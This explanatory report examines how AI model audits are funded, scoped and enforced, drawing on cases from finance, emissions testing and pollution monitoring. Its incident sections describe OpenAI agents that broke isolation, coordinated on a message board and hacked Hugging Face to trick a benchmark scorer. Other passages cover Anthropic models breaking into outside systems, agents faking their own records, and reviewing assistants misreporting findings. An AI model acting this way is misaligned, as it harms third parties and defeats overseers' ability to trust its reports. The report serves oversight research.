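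In 2008 New York's attorney general made the credit rating agencies charge borrowers in advance, so that an agency would be paid something even if its rating disappointed the borrower. The borrower could still choose a different agency for its next bond. Having investors pay has a weakness too, because a fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can also benefit from generous ratings.

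The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron's audit the year before, and another $27 million from consulting and other services. A strict audit would have put both sources of income at risk. *Making environmental audits honest*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, uses Enron as an example of auditors ignoring a client's dubious accounting. The scandal also destroyed Andersen, so the risk of losing the whole firm had not been enough to make its staff report accurately.

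Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to audit clients. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's directors instead of its managers, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

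Competition between auditors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they couldn't easily attract drivers with a lower price, but they could offer an easier test. The study was observational, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that fixing auditors' fees without also assigning auditors to clients could do harm, because leniency would be one of the few ways left to compete.

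### How AI companies choose their evaluators

AI developers mostly choose which outsiders test their models, and negotiate a separate contract with each. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also uses outsiders but publishes less about the arrangements, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of safety testing. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government.

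Philanthropists and AI developers fund the evaluators, though some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR's policy, at least until 2025, was to accept no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it did accept free access to models and free computing credits. An evaluator with this policy has no fee to lose by displeasing a developer, but it can still lose access. It needs the next model as much as an accountant needs next year's contract, because without it the evaluator has nothing current to test and less to show its donors.

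Brundage and colleagues warn that letting developers choose their evaluators may create implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access. The risk of losing access compounds over several releases. Suppose a mild report carries a 5% chance that the developer won't invite the evaluator back, and a harsh one carries a 30% chance. An evaluator would have an 81% chance of still having access after four mild reports, but only a 24% chance after four harsh ones. The evaluators that kept access would tend to be milder than those that lost it, even if no developer threatened anyone.

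There is little public evidence of how often this happens, and evaluators do publish unwelcome results. For example, SecureBio published its finding about the weak safeguard in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had already fixed the fault, so the finding did the company little harm. A finding that required a long delay would test the relationship more.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Funding can cast doubt on a benchmark even if nobody cheats. In November 2024 Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index discussed earlier, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch paid mathematicians to write them. The best models at the time solved about 2% of the problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

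Epoch disclosed only around that date that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this, and some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

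Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers. But a customer in December 2024 couldn't have known whether to believe the 25% score, and the verbal promise Epoch had from its funder couldn't settle the matter.

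OpenAI funded a test that might not otherwise have existed, and other developers have since used it. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and readers decide how much to trust the score, but it would not have removed the advantage OpenAI had from seeing the problems.

### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor. The table adds the likely strengths and weaknesses of each, most of which are inferences.

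| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The money is available now, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor may soften its findings to keep the client |
| An insurer | It loses money if it underestimates a risk | It cares only about losses that it has insured |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product works | Each may leave the expense to the others |
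| An industry levy | No single developer controls an auditor's income | An industry body might choose lenient auditors |
| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator can also assign the auditor | It depends on the regulator's competence and independence |
| Philanthropy | The auditor doesn't need fees from developers | Donors can lose interest, or own shares in a developer |

A levy could be small. If five developers each earned $20 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, somewhat more than the UK institute's annual funding.

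Insurers have the clearest financial reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses up to their coverage limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million. It will care whether an auditor has overlooked a fault that could cause $300 million of damage. But a fault that could cause $50 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same $500 million as a fault that could cause only that much, so it has little reason to spend more on finding the larger one. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate losses better than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

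Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they decline to recommend any model because there is little empirical evidence about how well the alternatives work, and it is unclear which would suit the AI industry. They call for urgent research. In the meantime, they want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

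This caution is reasonable, though some of the paper's many contributors have a stake in the answer, including employees of organisations that evaluate AI models and two people from a company that works on AI insurance. The results from Gujarat are also stronger evidence against the usual arrangement than for any particular replacement. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, how the auditor was paid and who checked the work, so a levy that left the choice with the developer would copy only part of it.

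### What the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires each developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer obeys the law and assesses its internal controls. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer must then publish a summary of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

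McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill before it was signed. It reports that the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the results. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But the $120,000 at stake in the earlier example was profit from future years, and a developer that dislikes its 2028 audit can presumably hire a different auditor for 2029.

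In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that this duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators, so the developer itself looks for them. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

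The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create a stricter system with two kinds of audit. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The same ban on fees that depend on the results would apply. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, or verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed them.

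| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring another |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant; the regulator could decertify |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Presumably the developer, unless the evaluator has other funding | Presumably the developer |
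| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer, since the bill sets no rule |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from those with a licence | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, but the government can revoke the licence |

The licence is the most important difference between the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This threat of revocation would raise L in the earlier formula. Verifiers would also have to disclose their funding sources and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to suppress an unfavourable report.

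Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They argue that the public knows about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification. Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers, who could improve their methods over time. Competition might improve those methods, but the garages in New York also competed, and drivers rewarded the lenient ones.

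A verifier would also have very few potential clients. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of top-tier companies at roughly five, so a verifier that worked for two of them would lose half its top-tier business if one left. The threat of losing its licence might not outweigh the threat of losing that business, because disasters that would expose a lenient verifier are rare. If the chance of one were 2% each year, the verifier would have an 82% chance of going undetected for ten years. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, faced a 20% chance of a back-check on every reading.

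The bill lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Officials could use this power for something like back-checks, but the bill does not require them to do so regularly.

These rules may change before any of them takes effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act and that Congress now has two rival proposals. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the first audits in Illinois, and it again leaves the hiring to the developers.

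A legislator who wanted to follow Gujarat's experiment more closely could have the Commerce Department assign a licensed verifier to each developer and set and collect the fee. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat. Dozens of firms there could do the same measurements, but AI evaluators specialise and few could examine a whole company. The department could instead appoint a verifier for a single fixed term that the developer could neither end nor renew. But Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years at a plant, and they still filed false reports, probably because other plants were also looking for a lenient auditor. A fixed term would work only if the department also chose the verifier's next client.

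## What auditors can check: access, surprise checks and secret tests

Even an honest, independent auditor can mislead readers if the developer chooses which results the auditor sees. Suppose a new model fails five of a developer's 20 safety tests, and the developer gives the auditor files only for the other 15. The auditor, whom a regulator chose and paid, carefully repeats those 15 tests and correctly reports that the results are accurate, but readers of the audit don't learn about the five failures.

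An audit can mislead in this way even if the developer does not deliberately hide anything. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company runs many versions of its models. An auditor may examine the public version while the company's researchers use one with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Or the public product may be secure while insecure computers store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could then copy the model and run it without safeguards.

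### What the auditor may see

An auditor with access only to outputs sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does. If the model refuses, the refusal may come from a filter that an attacker could get around, so the auditor also needs a version with the safeguards switched off. With access to some of the model's internal activity, the auditor can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. With the full weights, the auditor can retrain the model to see what further abilities emerge. Company records, such as incident reports, meeting minutes and accounts of computer use, help show whether managers followed their own release procedure.

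Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Outputs of several versions and a few documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company hides |
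| AAL-2 | Some internals, sample logs, records and interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and undisclosed models |
| AAL-3 | Full weights and records, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, and tampering with the monitoring itself |
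| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of the hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies invested heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR more direct access and more editorial independence than outsiders had received before, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That work seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

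A developer can still refuse to hand over a file. If the auditor assumes that missing files are about as good as the rest, the developer gains by withholding every file that is worse than average. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without an adequate reason. This rule can be hard to apply because a file may contain both a bad result and a real trade secret, which gives the company an adequate reason to withhold it.

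### Drawing claims at random

An auditor who can't check everything should choose what to check by lot. Suppose a developer makes 50 claims, five of them false, and the auditor has time to check 10. The chance that a random draw contains no false claim is

(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31,

so the auditor has a 69% chance of picking at least one. That chance falls quickly if the developer, who knows which claims are true, helps to choose.

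| Who chooses the 10 claims | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| The auditor draws all 10 | 69% |
| The developer picks 5, the auditor draws 5 | 46% |
| The developer picks 9, the auditor draws 1 | 12% |
| The developer picks all 10 | 0% |

Drawing 20 claims at random instead of 10 raises the chance of picking at least one false claim from 69% to 93%. But the auditor may not recognise a false claim after picking it. If each check exposes a false claim only half the time, an auditor who draws 10 has a 42% chance of exposing at least one. The draw also has to come as a surprise, like the back-checks in Gujarat, or the developer will tidy up the claims it knows the auditor will examine.

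### A list to draw from

An auditor needs a complete list of claims before choosing which to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a list for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would have to file a claim inventory if they asserted that a highly capable model was safe enough, was below a danger threshold or had adequate safeguards. Reporting a benchmark score would not require an inventory unless they used the score to support such a claim.

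For each claim, the authors would specify which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running and with what uncertainty. They would also list the evidence a reviewer needs and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** The authors release the test questions, code and scoring rules, and may make the claim in full.
- **Controlled.** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or an approved auditor examines the evidence. The authors may make a strong but qualified claim.
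- **Restricted.** No outsider may see the evidence. The authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Suppose a company tests a model with 2,400 questions about biological weapons and concludes that the model is below the danger threshold. It can't publish the questions, but a panel could read them in confidence. If the company refuses, it may still report that it ran the test but has to drop the conclusion, so it can't use secrecy to protect the claim from scrutiny.

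The proposal begins with five questions on the conference's existing checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would handle at most five papers per conference. The plan's main weakness is that companies make many of their most important safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers want the prestige of peer review. Some do, but a company that only wants to justify a release doesn't need it. An author can also leave a claim off the inventory, so an auditor would have to compare the inventory with the company's other publications.

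Outsiders often can't repeat even ordinary tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published result omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce it. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. Similar disagreements might appear among the pairs with only one reported score if a second party tested them.

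### Secret tests and advance registration

In a held-out test, the tester writes new tasks, keeps them from the developer, runs the model and publishes the score. Epoch AI's reserved set of FrontierMath problems and Gray Swan's private scenarios both work this way. A model can't have memorised answers that its developer never had, so benchmark contamination can't inflate its score.

Measuring that inflation requires many tasks. Suppose a model scores 68% on a public benchmark but would score 60% on new tasks of the same difficulty. With 100 held-out tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the tester could easily miss the gap. With 600 tasks, the margin is about 4 points.

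Testing a model through the developer's ordinary service can expose secret tasks, because every question goes to the developer's computers, where someone could save it and train the next model on it. The developer might also recognise the tester's account and give it a better version of the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence a test, like those regulators already use to test car emissions. Even there, the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Secrecy also makes the tester's mistakes harder to find. Engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, but customers can't read the tasks in a private benchmark.

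Registration addresses a different kind of inflation. Before testing begins, the developer files a plan with an outside body, specifying the model, the tests, the settings, the number of attempts and the score that would count as crossing a threshold. Afterwards the developer has to publish every result. Medical researchers register clinical trials for this reason. AI developers rarely do anything so strict, though OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions for an outside investigation in July 2026 before METR saw the evidence. A full register would have revealed that Meta was testing 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. It would also stop a company from deciding what its threshold means after seeing the score.

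A developer can get around the register by running the tests privately first and registering only those it expects to do well on. Using fresh tasks in the registered test reduces the benefit, because a model variant that scored best in private by luck will usually score lower on new tasks. But a developer whose model is strong in mathematics and weak in medicine can still register only the mathematics tests. To discover the medical tests, an auditor would need a record of every test the developer ran.

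### Complete logs and signed results

Software that neither the model nor the testing team controls can log every run automatically. The auditor compares the log with the published results and asks about any run missing from the results. The auditor can then check the log against records of computer use. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the logged runs used 6.5 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 700,000. Some chips will have been idle or broken, so this check could still miss a small secret run.

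Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how hard it is to assemble a complete log. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan had missed some transcripts of models with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff noticed these in August, while collecting files to share with METR for an outside check, and found a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple filter picked out, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

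Random sampling would have been almost useless here. If each incident occupied a single transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Sampling works well for finding common faults, but to find rare ones an auditor has to search the whole record and know what to search for. The record also has to be genuine, and OpenAI's agents have shown that they can fake parts of their own records.

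Hardware can help show that a particular model produced a particular score. A suitable chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement about what it has run. The statement includes a fingerprint of the model, which is a short code calculated from its weights that changes if even one weight does. An auditor can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the model on sale. This would stop a developer from editing a score, or from entering a special model on a leaderboard and selling a different one.

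The technology is at an early stage. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, using secure areas that protect both the model and the test. So far, these trials have involved only small systems that nobody uses commercially. A skilled attacker might also tamper with the chips. And if a developer trains its model on the answers beforehand, the chip will still sign the resulting score, because the score accurately records what the model did.

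### China's automatic pollution monitors

China has already made this kind of change on a large scale, by taking air-pollution monitoring away from local governments. The central government had judged local officials partly by the results of the monitoring they ran. In the 2010s, it installed automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to the national authorities.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) made 654 comparisons of the pollution cities reported immediately before and after switching to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a change in the national economy or the season can't explain the jump. If the new figures were accurate, a city with a true level of 135 had been reporting 100, or about 26% too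 little.

Better instruments might explain part of the jump, but it was larger in cities with more pollution to hide and in poorer ones, which suggests that officials had also been underreporting pollution. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the old reports had probably led some of them to go without protection.

Officials kept cheating after air monitoring was automated. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors' air intakes. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people of interfering with six monitors in Linfen about a hundred times. The monitors correctly measured the air that reached them, but officials had changed that air, much as a developer might train a model on the test answers before a signed test.

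### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical proofs are the best example of claims that outsiders can verify. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Anyone can download such a proof and run the check. A reader still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem the company announced, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. But one correct proof is enough, no matter who paid the checker or how many failed attempts the company left out.

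Few safety claims can take this form. To prove that a model never gives dangerous help, a developer would need an exact definition of dangerous help, which depends on who is asking and what they already know. It would also have to reason about billions of weights and a practically unlimited number of possible conversations. Proofs are more realistic for the simpler programs around a model. A developer might prove, for example, that its logging software never lets an agent delete an entry. The auditor would then not have to take that claim on trust, though an administrator could still switch the software off.

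### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, let outsiders try some of these methods on a real case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI's offices. As usual, METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

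OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR objected that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and provided 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent that a search linked to the message board where the agents had planned the attack. To find out what was still missing, the team drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its files had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The team could test OpenAI's selection without relying on OpenAI's word because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

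They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they aimed to trick the program that would score them. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the account, but the account still included these unflattering findings.

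The team was limited mostly in what it could ask. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

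OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the assessment informed the company's own analysis. This is not an endorsement by METR, though readers could easily take it as one. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

### When the evidence is confidential

An auditor who has seen secret evidence can at least tell readers how much it matters. METR (2025) began doing this with a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator read the full text and asked four questions about the redactions:

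- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Were its stated reasons sound?
- Did it strike a fair balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did any of the hidden material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed five passages. METR thought that publishing them would harm the company somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, although part of one passage could have been published safely.

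The report also omitted other information without a redaction to alert readers. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks. It also said that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR adjusted several of its criticisms because of such private answers, but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published each answer.

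An outside reviewer's agreement with a safety claim can also mislead people who don't know what the reviewer thought of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic's own case, which METR found inadequate, relied on a small survey of employees and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

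METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed an older arrangement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For two reviews in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

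It soon needed that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because they can't see the evidence, but they know that it exists and that the removed material matters. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

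### AI models as auditors

METR had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so its researchers gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an attacking agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR didn't notice its assistants lying deliberately, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

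Judging whether safety work is good seems to be harder still for AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points, so the best model may have done little better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

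Choosing between research proposals isn't the same as auditing, and models may be better at judging finished work. But auditors face similar questions, such as whether an experiment could have detected the danger it was designed to find. Companies already ask models for opinions of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, contains a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. TASTE suggests that models' judgments of whether a safety argument is convincing would be close to chance. Models are more useful to auditors for narrow searches whose results people can check, such as finding every transcript in which an agent contacted an outside website.

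## Penalties, disclosure laws and protection for staff who speak up

An auditor can expose a developer's false claim, but a regulator or court decides the penalty. If they penalize developers for disclosing bad news rather than for making false claims, the next report will probably be less accurate.

Suppose attackers get past a developer's safeguard in 8% of attempts. To make models safer, a regulator fines developers $1 million for each percentage point of failure they report. The developer would pay $8 million if it reported the true rate, but $2 million if it reported 2%. The regulator could instead check one report in five and fine developers $10 million for each percentage point they hid. The developer would then pay nothing for an honest report, and hiding 6 points would cost it $12 million on average.

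| Expected cost to the developer | Reports the true 8% | Reports 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for each point reported | $8 million | $2 million |
| Fine for each point hidden, one report in five checked | $0 | $12 million |
| Both fines, one report in five checked | $8 million | $14 million |
| Both fines, one report in 20 checked | $8 million | $5 million |

If the regulator uses both fines, honesty saves the developer money only while hiding a point costs more on average than admitting it. With a 1-in-20 chance of being checked, hiding a point costs an average of $500,000 and admitting it costs $1 million, so the developer lies.

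If the regulator fines only false reports, the developer has no reason to improve the safeguard. The regulator can create that reason by adding a second fine based on its own measurements, so that the developer can't reduce the fine by lying. The regulator also needs a rule for developers that never run the test, because they can't be fined for misreporting a result they don't have.

### Prosecutions for false AI claims

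US agencies already punish "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do or claims to use AI when it doesn't. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, settled its first such cases in March 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, had brought 13 cases by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

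| Company | Claim | What the government said was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | AI guided their investment advice | They lacked the AI capabilities they advertised | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Kubient | Its AI had caught fake views of advertisements in huge amounts of data | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
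| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate | No fine |
| CMG and two marketing firms | Their AI listened to conversations through smart devices | They resold email lists | $930,000 in total |

The government has to prove different things for different charges. For the most serious civil fraud charges, the SEC must show that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. Carelessness is enough for some lesser charges. Criminal prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, and it can act against a company that had too little evidence for its claim, even without proving the claim false.

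The case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, depends on what he knew. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger raised more than $40 million while he knew that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero". Prosecutors say he restricted access to Nate's dashboard showing the rate, told staff to keep the figure secret and called it a trade secret. If they can prove this, they will have evidence that he made a false statement and knew it was false. Quinn Emanuel expects the case to be the first real test of AI-washing law, because companies settled the earlier SEC cases without admitting or denying the findings.

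The FTC's order against Workado is closer to a rule against inflation as defined here, because it doesn't depend on what the company knew. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Workado may claim a level of accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and it must keep its test data. But Benesch, another law firm, reports that the order carried no fine. The settlement in a case against Air AI, which sold business opportunities, included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. Such a penalty does little to deter a company that expects to end up either rich or bankrupt.

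None of these companies develops the most advanced models. That could change, since the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to give investors accurate information (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). However, the total number of cases the SEC brought fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), though Woodcock and his colleagues say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

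Vague claims are harder to prosecute. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies that saying "we are working on" a feature may carry a different legal risk from saying the product has it. If someone predicts that a model will transform medicine within five years, nobody can prove them wrong until then, and even if the prediction fails, they may have believed it. A 1995 law also protects listed companies from investors' lawsuits over many forecasts if they include meaningful warnings.

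Safety assurances are often equally hard to test in court. When OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it gave no failure rate that a court could check against measurements. A prosecutor would probably need an internal document showing that the company didn't believe this or knew of results that undercut it. The FTC did succeed against Evolv, which made a more concrete safety claim. Evolv sold AI scanners to schools and, according to the FTC, falsely claimed that they would detect all weapons. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* lists Evolv among the companies that settled.

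### What California and New York require

Two state laws deal directly with safety claims by AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) with New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Publish it, follow it and describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
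| Changes to the framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
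| Protection for staff | Yes, mainly for those who work on serious safety risks | None in the act |

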